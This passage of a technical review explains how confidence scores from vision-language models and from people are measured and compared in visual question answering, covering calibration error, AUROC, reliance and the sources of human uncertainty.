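# Human and model confidence in visual question answering: how people combine them, and what explanations change

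## The task, the judgements people make and how they are measured

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image or video. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, introduced the open-ended form of the task, in which a system answers a freely worded question about an image in words. They had visually impaired users and intelligence analysts in mind. Most VQA systems today are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. These models make mistakes, so users have to decide whether to believe each answer. The answer often comes with a confidence score and an explanation to help them decide. The confidence score is a number or phrase meant to indicate how likely the answer is to be correct. The explanation can be anything shown to justify or account for the answer, from a heatmap to a written rationale.

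### One trial and three judgements

In an example from *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), a photograph shows a building with a clock on its side. The question is "What period of the day does this photo reflect?" and the options are morning, noon, afternoon and dawn. The person and all the percentages below are imaginary.

The person looks at the photograph, answers "afternoon" and puts the chance of being right at 60%. The model's answer then appears as "noon", with a displayed confidence of 85% and a short explanation that there is a clock on the building and that the light and shadows suggest the sun is at its peak. After wavering, the person switches to "noon" and gives it a 65% chance of being right. The correct answer was "afternoon". The explanation mentioned the clock but left out the time it showed, which the person needed to check the model's answer.

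The person's self-confidence, 60% here, is how likely they think their own answer is to be correct before they see the model's. Their confidence in the model's answer is the chance they give to "noon". Their final confidence is how likely they think the answer they settle on is to be correct, after seeing the model's. The last two are both 65% here only because the person switched to "noon". If they had stayed with "afternoon" at 55%, their confidence in "noon" could have been at most 45%. When the person switched, the chance they gave to "noon" rose from at most 40% to 65%. The step from 60% to 65% does not measure that change, because the 60% was for "afternoon" and the 65% for "noon".

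Studies differ in which judgements they collect. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used tables of personal data, not images, and had people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. When the model served as an adviser, people reported their self-confidence before seeing its prediction and their final confidence afterwards. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used abstract visual puzzles with a missing panel. In one of its experiments, people gave an answer and a confidence rating three times per puzzle.

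*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) used VQA proper but gave its 90 participants a different task. They saw an image and a question, and in some trials an explanation too. They predicted whether the system would answer correctly and rated their confidence in that prediction. They did not answer the question themselves, and they saw the system's answers and probabilities only afterwards. The task in He and colleagues' study differed even more from the clock trial described above, because participants could not see the image and had to judge from the text whether the model's answer was accurate.

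In the experiment by Alipour and colleagues, the person with the clock photograph would predict "wrong" if they expected the system to fail, and they might be very sure of that prediction. Their high rating would then mean low confidence in the model's answer. In the puzzle experiment, a high rating means that the person is sure of a solution. The sentence "explanations raised users' confidence" could describe a result from either experiment, but it would mean something different in each. Neither rating can be converted into the other, so it makes no sense to average the results or to treat one experiment as a replication of the other.

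The studies also measure confidence on different scales. Li and colleagues used a slider from 51% to 100%, and Cohen and colleagues used a rating from 1 to 5. Agrawal and colleagues asked the people who supplied their reference answers, "Do you think you were able to answer the question correctly?", and offered "no", "maybe" and "yes". Only the percentage slider lets researchers compare stated confidence directly with the share of correct answers.

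### From a fixed list of answers to written text

The system that Alipour and colleagues used was typical of its time. It encoded the image and the question as numbers, gave more weight to the image regions relevant to the question, and picked one of 3,000 candidate answers. *From Image to Language* (2023), a survey of the field, writes this kind of VQA as a classification problem:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; p(a \mid v, q; \theta)$$

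Here v is the image, q the question, θ the model's parameters and A the fixed list. The model assigns a probability to each candidate and returns the highest. A confidence score therefore came almost for free. Alipour and colleagues displayed the five most probable answers with their probabilities, plus an overall certainty figure based on how evenly the probability spread over the list. Explanations also drew on the machinery: a heatmap showed which regions had received the most weight. (Their written explanations combined those weights with descriptions of the image that human annotators had supplied.)

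*Unifying Vision-and-Language Tasks via Text Generation* (Cho, Lei and colleagues, 2021) dropped the list of answers and had the model write its answer, as a language model does. This model did better than the classifiers on questions with rare answers, and one architecture could serve seven benchmarks. The large VLMs that *Visual question answering* (Huynh, 2025) surveys as an emerging field also write their answers. Such a model assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, given the image, the question and the tokens before it. "Afternoon", "in the afternoon" and "about three o'clock" may all be the same answer, but each has its own probability. Developers can get a single confidence score from such a model in several ways, and the scores do not all measure the same thing.

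Explanations similarly changed from heatmaps to text. A heatmap could highlight the wrong part of the photograph, but text can also describe something that isn't in it, such as a shadow. He and colleagues distinguish a chain of thought, which the model writes first and then conditions its answer on, from a post hoc justification, which it writes after answering. A user who sees only the finished text may not know which one they are reading.

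Agrawal and colleagues judged whether a system's answer was correct by comparing it with ten human answers to the same question. The system got full marks if at least three people had given the same answer, and a third of a mark for each match if fewer had. This worked because about 89% of the answers were single words. *From Image to Language* points out that longer written answers are harder to mark. Any errors in marking carry over into measures that compare confidence with correctness.

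### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Of all the answers someone gives at 80%, 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which applies to people and models alike. Sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers. In the notation that Li and colleagues use for people's self-confidence:

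$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

N is the number of answers, M the number of bins and |B_m| the number of answers in bin m. Zero is perfect.

Suppose someone gives ten answers, five at 90% confidence and five at 60%, and gets three right in each group. Accuracy is 0.60 in both groups, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 in the first and zero in the second. Each group holds half of the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

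Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever its average level. If we relabel the five answers at 90% as 60%, the ECE falls to zero, but the scores are useless for telling a right answer from a wrong one. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. That model is perfectly calibrated but has no discriminative power.

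Discrimination is commonly measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. You draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you win, counting a tie as half a win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten original answers, six correct and four incorrect, make 24 such pairs. The bet wins six, loses six and ties twelve, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so the scores had no discrimination even before the relabelling.

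The opposite failure also occurs. If a model gives 90% confidence to six correct answers and 80% to four incorrect ones, its AUROC is 1, but its ECE, with the two values in separate bins, is very poor: 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.38. A user who took 80% at face value would accept all four errors, although rejecting every answer below 90% would avoid them without losing a correct answer. Putting all ten answers into one bin lowers the ECE to 0.26, because the underconfidence on the correct answers offsets part of the overconfidence on the others. ECE figures calculated with different bins are therefore not strictly comparable.

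AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can compute it from a rating of 1 to 5. ECE needs scores expressed as probabilities. He and colleagues use a third measure, which they call discriminability: the mean score on correct answers minus the mean score on incorrect ones. In the example just given, it would be only 0.10, even though the scores perfectly separate correct from incorrect answers.

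Discrimination is usually the more useful property for someone deciding which answers to accept. Yona and colleagues, who write about text questions, simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71, a value typical of the published results they reviewed. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, about 28% of correct answers would still be withheld.

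### Four combinations of right and wrong

The person answers each question before seeing the model's answer, and each of these two answers is either right or wrong. The table gives made-up counts for 100 questions and the results for two imaginary people who gave the same first answers and then saw the same model's answers.

| Person's first answer | Model's answer | Questions | Anna ends up right on | Ben ends up right on |
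|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 22 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 75 | 75 |

Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong. It loses points in the second row, where Anna gives up 12 correct answers of her own. Under-reliance is rejecting the model when it is right. It loses Anna three points and Ben 15 in the third row. Complementarity means that person and model together do better than either alone. The person alone scores 65 here and the model alone 75, so a team needs at least 76. Someone who picked the right answer whenever either of the two had it would score 90. To beat the model, a person must correct more of its errors than they reject of its correct answers. Anna corrects three errors and rejects three correct answers, and Ben does 15 of each, so neither beats the model.

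Anna and Ben are equally accurate, but Anna trusts the model too much and Ben too little, which the bottom row doesn't show. An interface that helps one of them may well harm the other.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable. They saw photographs, specifications and advice from a model that was right on 75% of the cars. When the model gave only its overall advice, 61.8% of decisions were correct. The figure was 66.9% when participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with an explanation. These participants followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, compared with 43.8%). The second difference was too small for a statistical test across the four versions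 of the interface to detect. There is no sign that the additions made people better at telling good advice from bad. They agreed with the model more, and the model was usually right. Both groups scored below the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

Papers define the reliance measures differently, and the choice of definition can change a rate several times over. Li and colleagues count over-reliance only where the person's first answer was right, and divide by the total number of tasks, which gives Anna a rate of 12%. Dividing by only the 15 questions on which she could have made this error gives 80%. Cohen and colleagues measure "error recovery", the share of the model's wrong answers that the person rejects and replaces with the correct one. When a question has several options, a person may reject the wrong answer "noon" but then choose "morning", which is also wrong.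 With two options, as in the car experiment, rejecting a wrong answer always produces the right one. The study by He and colleagues, in which participants gave no answers of their own, measures how often people believe an incorrect answer.

### Answering first or seeing the advice at once

In the answer-first design, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, the person answers before seeing any advice. In a typical trial from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a person's profile, make a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. They then see the model's prediction with a written explanation, and give their decision and confidence again. The clock trial has the same form.

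Researchers need the person's first answer to know which row of the table above a question belongs to. It also lets them compare the observed result with what an ideal combination of the person's prediction and the model's would achieve. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes this comparison and sets out the argument for it most formally.

 

Cohen and colleagues presented the model's advice in stages. Their 27 participants answered alone, then saw the model's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their answer after each. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the model's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, so the whole gain came from the answer and the explanation added nothing measurable. If participants had seen the answer and explanation together, the study could not have separated their effects.

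Seeing the advice at once is closer to how most people use a VLM, and Mishra and colleagues chose it for the car experiment. But this design doesn't record what people thought before they saw the advice, so someone who ends on the model's correct answer may have followed the model or may have known the answer already. A separate group that works unaided can provide part of this information. Cohen and colleagues included one in a second experiment with harder puzzles, where people without advice got 24.6% right. That average doesn't show whether a particular participant abandoned a correct answer. Mishra and colleagues had no unaided group. Their teams did worse than the model alone, which rules out complementarity, but their figures don't show how much the advice improved people's decisions.

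A drawback of the answer-first design is that committing to an answer can change what people do next. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which people followed wrong advice less often when the explanation came after their first decision. The effect is not dependable. In the paper's own experiment, explanations that directly countered the person's choice left over-reliance about as high as ordinary explanations did, perhaps because they were more persuasive. Answer-first experiments may therefore underestimate over-reliance in settings where people see the model's answer from the start.

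## What a multimodal model's confidence score measures

In the clock example, the model answered "noon" with a displayed confidence of 85%. A developer can get such a number from the probability of the top answer, the spread of probability over all the answers, or the average probability of the words in a written answer. The developer can also ask the model to state a number, or ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives that answer. These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer. Users want to know how likely the answer is to be correct, and none of the methods measures that directly.

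### Scores from token probabilities

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, told the model to reply with a single option label, such as A or B, and read off z, the log-probability of each label. They then rescaled the probabilities of the K labels so that they add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

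The confidence score is the largest of these values. It is the probability that the model writes that label next, given the image, the question and the instruction, and given that it writes one of the listed labels. A well-trained model tends to put more probability on correct labels, but the calculation doesn't check whether a label is correct. If the correct answer is missing from the options, the values still add up to 1, and the score may still be close to 1.

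The top probability also ignores how the rest is spread. Suppose "noon" gets 0.6. The remaining 0.4 might all go to "afternoon", or the other three options might share it equally. Entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and 2 bits when four options are equally likely. If the top option has 0.6, entropy is 0.97 bits when "afternoon" gets the remaining 0.4 and 1.60 bits when three options share it equally, so the model looks more certain when it has a single strong rival answer. The gap between the top two options, which Dang and colleagues also use, makes the model look less certain in that case, because the gap is 0.20 with the single rival and 0.47 with three. Neither number is a probability, so a developer has to convert it before showing it to a user as a percentage.

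When the model writes its answer freely, the usual score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, uses this score, which for an answer of n tokens is:

$$\mathrm{conf} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

Each p is the probability of one token, given the image, the question and the tokens before it. Suppose the model writes "in the afternoon" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.99 and 0.8 for the three words. The probability of the whole phrase is their product, 0.40, but their geometric mean is 0.73. Using the mean keeps answers from scoring low just because they are long. But it also allows words unrelated to the image to raise the score, as "the" does here, because it is almost certain to follow "in" whatever the image shows.

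Both 0.40 and 0.73 are scores for a single wording of the answer. The model might also give 0.30 to "afternoon" and 0.15 to "about three o'clock". If all three wordings count as the same answer, its total probability is 0.85. A low probability for a phrase can therefore mean that the model has split its probability among several wordings of the same answer. Erol also notes that on yes-or-no questions the mean mixes confidence in the answer with the fluency of the sentence around it, and that long captions accumulate improbable words, which lower the mean.

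If the model writes a chain of thought first, the probability of its answer also depends on that text. A model that has just written that the sun is at its peak will assign "noon" a high probability, whether or not the sun is at its peak in the photograph.

Dang and colleagues point out that developers can get token probabilities for commercial models through standard APIs. A developer may therefore have a score that the user never sees.

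### Stated scores and repeated samples

A model can also state its confidence in words or figures. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) uses a second pass, in which the model is given the question and its own answer and must reply with only a number. Dang and colleagues asked for a percentage for every option. Of the five scores, only the stated one is presented from the start as a chance of being correct. But the model generates "85" as text, just as it generates an answer such as "noon", and the figure need not match the token probabilities. The percentages for the options also need not add up to 100.

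Models sometimes omit the confidence score they were asked to state. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* drops those answers from its analysis of stated scores, while Dang and colleagues enter a default of 50 out of 100. Results for a model that often omits the score will depend partly on this choice.

The last method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words. If seven out of ten answers are "noon", the score is 0.7. The score estimates how often the model gives that answer at that level of randomness. For a one-word answer sampled directly from the model's own probabilities, it approaches the token probability but takes many times the computation. The method is more useful for longer answers, because different wordings of the same answer can be merged before counting. Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Refine and Align*, used GPT-3.5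 to merge answers that meant the same thing, though the answers came from several models.

Agreement between sampled answers can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. A model that always fails to detect the hands of the clock may answer "noon" in all ten samples. Pandey and colleagues also describe an earlier method that measured agreement by how much the wording of sampled answers overlapped. It improved calibration notably only when the model received human-written captions instead of the images, which suggests that agreement is a weaker guide when the difficulty is in interpreting the image.

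### A score of 0.999 for every answer

Erol tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of open-ended questions about images. The confidence score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It averaged 0.999, but only 55.6% of the answers were right. All 2,000 scores fell into the top bin, from 0.9 to 1, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the difference between the average score and the accuracy, 0.443.

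A score is informative only if right and wrong answers tend to get different scores. Someone who knew the model's record on these questions would give any of its answers a 55.6% chance of being right, and seeing "99.9%" next to an answer should not change that estimate, because the wrong answers carry the same figure. Someone who took the score at face value would expect about two errors in 2,000 answers, but there were 888. The later decimals may differ enough for a program to rank the answers, but those differences disappear when an interface rounds the percentage.

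This result comes from one small open model, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and Erol marked its answers by a loose text match. Erol suggests that the short answers may partly explain the result, because a model trained to follow instructions may put nearly all the probability on one token whether or not it is right. A much smaller model, SmolVLM2-500M, got only 47.8% of the same questions right, but its scores were spread over several bins and its calibration error was lower, at 0.228, so its score may have been more useful despite its lower accuracy.

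Qwen2.5-VL-7B also put all its scores in the top bin when it wrote captions for 2,000 images. Under a lenient test that required one matching word, 91.1% of the captions counted as correct. This higher accuracy lowered the calibration error to 0.087, although the scores were no more informative than before.

Dang and colleagues tested the same model on six sets of multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the option label as its confidence score. The table compares this token score with the percentage the model stated. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

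| Questions | ECE, token score | ECE, stated score | AUROC, token score | AUROC, stated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general) | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| MMStar (general) | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| ConBench (general) | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| ScienceQA (science) | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro (hard, many subjects) | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

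So the token probabilities of Qwen2.5-VL-7B can be very informative. The two studies differ in their questions, their answer format and how they calculate the score, and neither isolates which of these caused the results to differ. Together they show that a model's confidence can't be judged in general from one type of score on one set of questions.

The stated scores were mostly poor. On the three general sets they were worse than chance, because the model tended to state higher percentages for its wrong answers than for its right ones. But on MMMU-Pro they separated right from wrong answers better than the token probabilities did. Larger commercial models don't always have good token scores either. GPT-4o's token scores had an AUROC of 0.91 on MMBench but only 0.53 on the diagrams, with a calibration error of 0.55.

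Dang and colleagues then combined the token score, the stated score and the agreement between the two into one number, using questions with known answers to set the weights. This usually improved calibration but often improved discrimination little. For InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, the calibration error fell from 0.42 with the better single score to 0.02 with the combined score, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.70 to 0.60. The combined score would give a user a more accurate idea of how often the model is right overall, but less help in spotting wrong answers.

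### Stated scores from larger commercial models

The first commercial models that accepted images already gave confidence scores that were too high. *Overconfidence is Key* (2024) reports an image recognition test in which Gemini Pro Vision stated an average confidence of 88.4% but was right half the time. GPT-4V was also overconfident, but its calibration error was lower, at 0.11 compared with 0.38 for Gemini.

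Later results depend heavily on the questions. On MMBench, Dang and colleagues found calibration errors of around 0.05 for the stated scores of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the three models' wrong answers tended to come with lower scores. *VMMU* (2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese questions that combine text and images, found much larger errors. Stated confidence averaged 96.8% for GPT-4.1, with a calibration error of 0.48, 93.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an error of 0.34, and 76.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, with an error of 0.28. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, was the most accurate of the four and had the lowest calibration error, 0.18, with stated confidence averaging only 56.7%.

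*VMMU* attributes the difference to reasoning. But o3 was the only reasoning model in the comparison, and the figures come from a single run, so something else about o3 may be responsible. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the figures may not apply to them. The contrast between the two benchmarks probably matters more for users, because a stated confidence of 95% may be roughly right on familiar material and far too high on questions in another language.

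### Whether a stated score depends on the model's own reasoning

A user who reads an explanation followed by "9 out of 10" may well take the 9 as a rating of that explanation. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence does assess its explanation. They mainly studied Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. The model described the image, reasoned about it, gave an answer and then stated its confidence from 0 to 10.

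In the first test, on four sets of mathematical questions with images, they replaced only one part of this text with a different version. They then compared the model's probabilities for the eleven possible scores under the two versions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1. They treated anything up to 0.1 as practically no difference. By this measure, replacing the description of the image made practically no difference in about 40% of cases, replacing the reasoning in 18 to 23%, and replacing the answer in 58 to 72%, even though the score is supposed to be the chance that the answer is correct.

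In the second test, they blocked the model's access to increasing shares of its own text, from none to all. The stated confidence fell slightly as the blocked share rose to 75%, then went up again when all the text was blocked. The model apparently doesn't need its reasoning to produce a score, and may be relying on the image and the question. Yang and colleagues point out that a model could have a low calibration error just by learning how often it gets questions of a given difficulty right, without checking anything about the particular case.

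The third test used the model's expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of 4,025 responses. The researchers obtained a confidence score just before each phrase and another at the end of the sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two scores differed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases, and the scores did not generally fall. One response contained six of these phrases and a wrong answer, and the model still gave it a confidence score of 9 out of 10.

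In the first test, a different description was not necessarily a worse one, so there may have been no reason for the score to change. Yang and colleagues therefore also built pairs of texts from ten benchmarks, one correct and the other with a single error. On a scale from 0 to 1, the correct text scored higher by an average of only 0.059 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.084 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

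Even this comparison is not entirely fair to the models, because when the error was in the description or the reasoning, the final answer stayed correct, and a score for the answer alone would be expected to drop less. The results are therefore stronger evidence against reading the score as a grade for the explanation than against reading it as the probability that the answer is right. They also come mostly from mathematical questions and from one family of models. InternVL3.5-8B, which the researchers added as a check, gave similar results, but it is built on a language model from the same family.

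In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 2 to 12 billion parameters on three VQA benchmarks. They found that word-for-word identical answers to the same question can receive very different confidence scores.

### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

The model in the clock example could have misread the clock, or read it correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish between these two errors. It can also stay high when the model has barely used the image. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* examined the fifth of each model's answers that depended least on the image. On HallusionBench, which contains visual illusions and misleading figures, 25 to 30% of these answers were wrong but had above-median confidence, for most of the models tested. On POPE, which asks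 whether an object is in the picture, the share was 5 to 15%.

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to give one score for what they see and another for how they reason. The model writes a description of the image and a chain of reasoning, with a score for each, and the two scores are combined by their harmonic mean:

$$\Phi = \frac{2 \, c_{\text{vis}} \, c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

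With 0.9 for seeing and 0.5 for reasoning, the harmonic mean is 0.90 / 1.4, or 0.64, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary average. Xiao and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because the lower score pulls it down more. If 0.9 were the chance that the description is right, and 0.5 the chance that the reasoning is right given a correct description, the chance that both are right would be lower still, at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The harmonic mean does not follow from any rule of probability. Training can still make the combined score match the share of correct answers, but then the two separate scores need not be probabilities.

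The training used 12,000 questions and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and receives rewards for the better ones. One reward was for correct answers, and another was for a combined score close to 1 on correct answers and close to 0 on wrong ones. Rewarding the seeing score was harder because nobody had marked which descriptions were right. Xiao and colleagues instead used a measure that is high when hiding 80% of the image greatly changes the model's word probabilities and the entropy of the words in the description is also low. When they checked this measure against another model's judgments of 1,500 descriptions, it separated good from bad with an AUROC of 0.75, so the signal used to train the seeing score is often wrong.

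On thirteen benchmarks, the training reduced the average calibration error of Qwen3-VL-4B from 0.421 to 0.098 and raised its AUROC from 0.52 to 0.76. Accuracy went up from 51.6% to 72.7%. For the 8-billion-parameter version the calibration error fell from 0.401 to 0.071. (The paper's text gives the starting value as 0.204, but the figures for the individual benchmarks average 0.401.)

Having two scores doesn't explain all of this improvement. RLCR, an existing training method with a single score, had already brought the smaller model to 70.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.167. Splitting the score in two without a separate reward for seeing barely changed the error (0.164) and slightly lowered the AUROC. The further improvement came with the reward for seeing and a heavier penalty for uncertain words in the descriptions behind wrong answers.

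Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from a set of mathematical questions that cannot be answered without them. Before the new training, the model's average stated confidence was still 0.70 without the images, compared with 0.93 with them. After the training, it was 0.22 without the images and 0.83 with them. This change is useful because the low score would at least warn a user that the model lacked the information it needed to answer.

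Yang and colleagues later ran their tests on the trained models and found that the scores depended even less on the model's own text. For the smaller model, replacing the description of the image made practically no difference to the score in 82 to 90% of cases, up from about 40% before training. Blocking access to the whole text slightly raised the average score for both model sizes, whereas before training it had lowered the score. Correct texts still scored higher than texts with an error, but the gap shrank from 0.059 to 0.053 for the smaller model and from 0.084 to 0.065 for the larger one. Yet Yang and colleagues also found the same large improvements in calibration error and AUROC.

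The two sets of results are compatible because Xiao and colleagues removed the image, while Yang and colleagues kept it and changed the description. The trained model may be judging how likely it is to succeed from the image and the question, without checking what it has written. If so, the combined score predicts whether the answer is right better than it did before training. But a user shown 0.9 for seeing and 0.5 for reasoning has little reason to conclude that the description is sound and only the reasoning needs checking.

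### Scores from several models that debate

Pandey and colleagues' method, AlignVQA, has four small VLMs answer the question, each with a different prompting strategy, and scores each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. In the paper's example, three models identify a fish as a cardinalfish, with scores of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.95, and the fourth answers "black howler" with a score of 0.90. Choosing the answer with the highest average score would select "black howler", which is wrong.

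A second group of models then debates the answers. Each debater is assigned one of the proposed answers, and answers that more models gave in the first round are more likely to be assigned. The debaters write arguments and rate each other's. Each reads one argument for its answer and one against before answering again. The majority answer becomes the final answer, and its confidence is the average score of the debaters who chose it, so a narrow majority and a unanimous one can end up with the same confidence.

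Pandey and colleagues also fine-tuned the first group of models with a penalty for misplaced confidence:

$$L = p_y(1 - p_{\max}) + (1 - p_y)\,p_{\max}$$

Here p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and p_max is the probability it gives to its top answer. If the model gives 0.9 to the correct answer, the penalty is 0.18. If it gives 0.9 to a wrong answer and 0.1 to the correct one, the penalty is 0.82.

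The table shows results on yes-or-no questions about radiology images (VQA-RAD) and on ScienceQA. Focal loss is an older training method that gives more weight to hard examples. Dirichlet recalibration adjusts the scores after training, and the researchers could not apply it to ScienceQA because they lacked the probabilities of the other options.

| System | VQA-RAD accuracy | VQA-RAD ECE | ScienceQA accuracy | ScienceQA ECE |
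|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B alone | 59.4% | 0.375 | 71.0% | 0.398 |
| LLaVA-OneVision alone | 47.0% | 0.232 | 67.2% | 0.335 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 69.0% | 0.295 | 69.7% | 0.302 |
| Phi-4-multimodal alone | 58.0% | 0.134 | 76.0% | 0.574 |
| Debate | 65.7% | 0.146 | 72.8% | 0.270 |
| Debate, Dirichlet recalibration | 65.7% | 0.041 | – | – |
| Debate, focal loss only | 68.5% | 0.073 | 74.4% | 0.180 |
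| Debate, focal loss and new penalty | 68.2% | 0.098 | 76.1% | 0.055 |

On the radiology questions, debate alone had a calibration error of 0.146. Pandey and colleagues emphasise the fall from 0.375, which was the error of Gemma, the worst calibrated of the four models on those questions. Phi-4 alone was slightly better calibrated than the debate, and Qwen alone was more accurate than any version of it. Dirichlet recalibration and focal loss also had lower calibration errors on these questions than the full method.

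The full method did much better on ScienceQA, where its error of 0.055 was the lowest in the table. Most of that improvement seems to come from the training, since Gemma alone, fine-tuned with the same penalty, reached 0.058. Pandey and colleagues evaluated calibration and accuracy but not discrimination, so their results don't show whether debate makes a score more useful for identifying wrong answers.

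## What a person's confidence measures, and how the model's score changes it

The person in the clock example gave "afternoon" a 60% chance of being right. That number doesn't show whether they struggled to see the hands of the clock, or saw them clearly but wondered whether one o'clock counts as noon or afternoon. It may also depend on how confident the model was on earlier questions, even though the person gives it before seeing the model's answer to this one.

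### Reasons for being unsure

*Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari, 2019) lists nine reasons why people answer the same visual question differently. Several of these reasons also explain why one person may be unsure. In each example below, someone gives their answer a 40% chance of being right (the percentages and some details are made up).

A blind person photographs a bottle and asks what drink is in it. The label is out of focus, and a helper guesses "lemonade". A sharper photograph would settle the question.

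Someone is asked "Where are the baby elephants?" and answers "on the grass". They can see the elephants clearly, but "right" and "next to mom and dad" would also fit, and they can't tell what the questioner wants to know.

Someone without medical training sees a sharp photograph of a rash and is unsure whether an insect bite or an allergy caused it. A dermatologist might be able to tell from the same photograph.

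A person asked what is in the sky might answer "plane" but suspect that the expected answer is "Boeing". Both answers are correct, and the person is unsure only about how theirs will be marked.

A model's answer could help with the rash if the model is better than the person at identifying skin conditions. It would help less with the bottle, because the model gets the same blurred photograph. With the elephants, it would only be another guess at what the questioner meant. The 40% is the same in every case, so a designer can't use it to decide whether to ask for a new photograph, a clearer question or a second opinion.

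The reasons also tend to occur together. Bhattacharya and colleagues took 44,955 questions that people had answered differently and had five crowd workers select every reason they thought applied to each one. Counting only reasons that at least two workers selected, more than 55% of the questions had three reasons. Ambiguity applied to 81.3% of the questions, differences in the level of detail to 72.9% and synonyms to 68.3%. Poor image quality applied to 23.8% of the questions from blind people but only 2.6% of those from VQAv2, which sighted people wrote. These figures reflect the workers' later judgments of why people's answers differed, so they don't show how often each reason made an individual unsure.

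Telling the reasons apart takes extra information. *VLM-UQBench* (2026), a benchmark for models, uses labels of this kind to build separate sets of questions in which the uncertainty comes from the image, the question, or both. Even with the labels, three experts had to review the questions and remove unclear cases.

### Doubt and disagreement

People can disagree without being unsure. One person may be certain that the elephants are "on the grass" and another that they are "on the right". People can also agree without much confidence, as when ten people all guess "lemonade". *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) measured disagreement and confidence in a related task, in which people judged whether a statement followed from a text or from an image. Their confidence was generally high, and about as high for images as for text. It varied with how much they agreed, but the paper treats confidence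 and disagreement as "related but complementary signals".

The VQAv2 data can be used to study both, because each of the ten human answers to a question has a confidence label of "yes", "maybe" or "no". Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement*, converted these labels into scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.01. They averaged the scores of people who gave the same answer, then averaged the results over the different answers to get one score per question. They divided the questions by score into three equal groups, with low, medium and high human uncertainty. They left out questions that everyone had answered the same way, which removed 39% of the questions in one of their two test sets.

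In that test set, questions with low uncertainty averaged a confidence score of 0.98 and 3.06 different answers, while those with high uncertainty averaged 0.64 and 4.82. Disagreement rose with uncertainty, but people still gave about three different answers per question even when almost everyone was sure.

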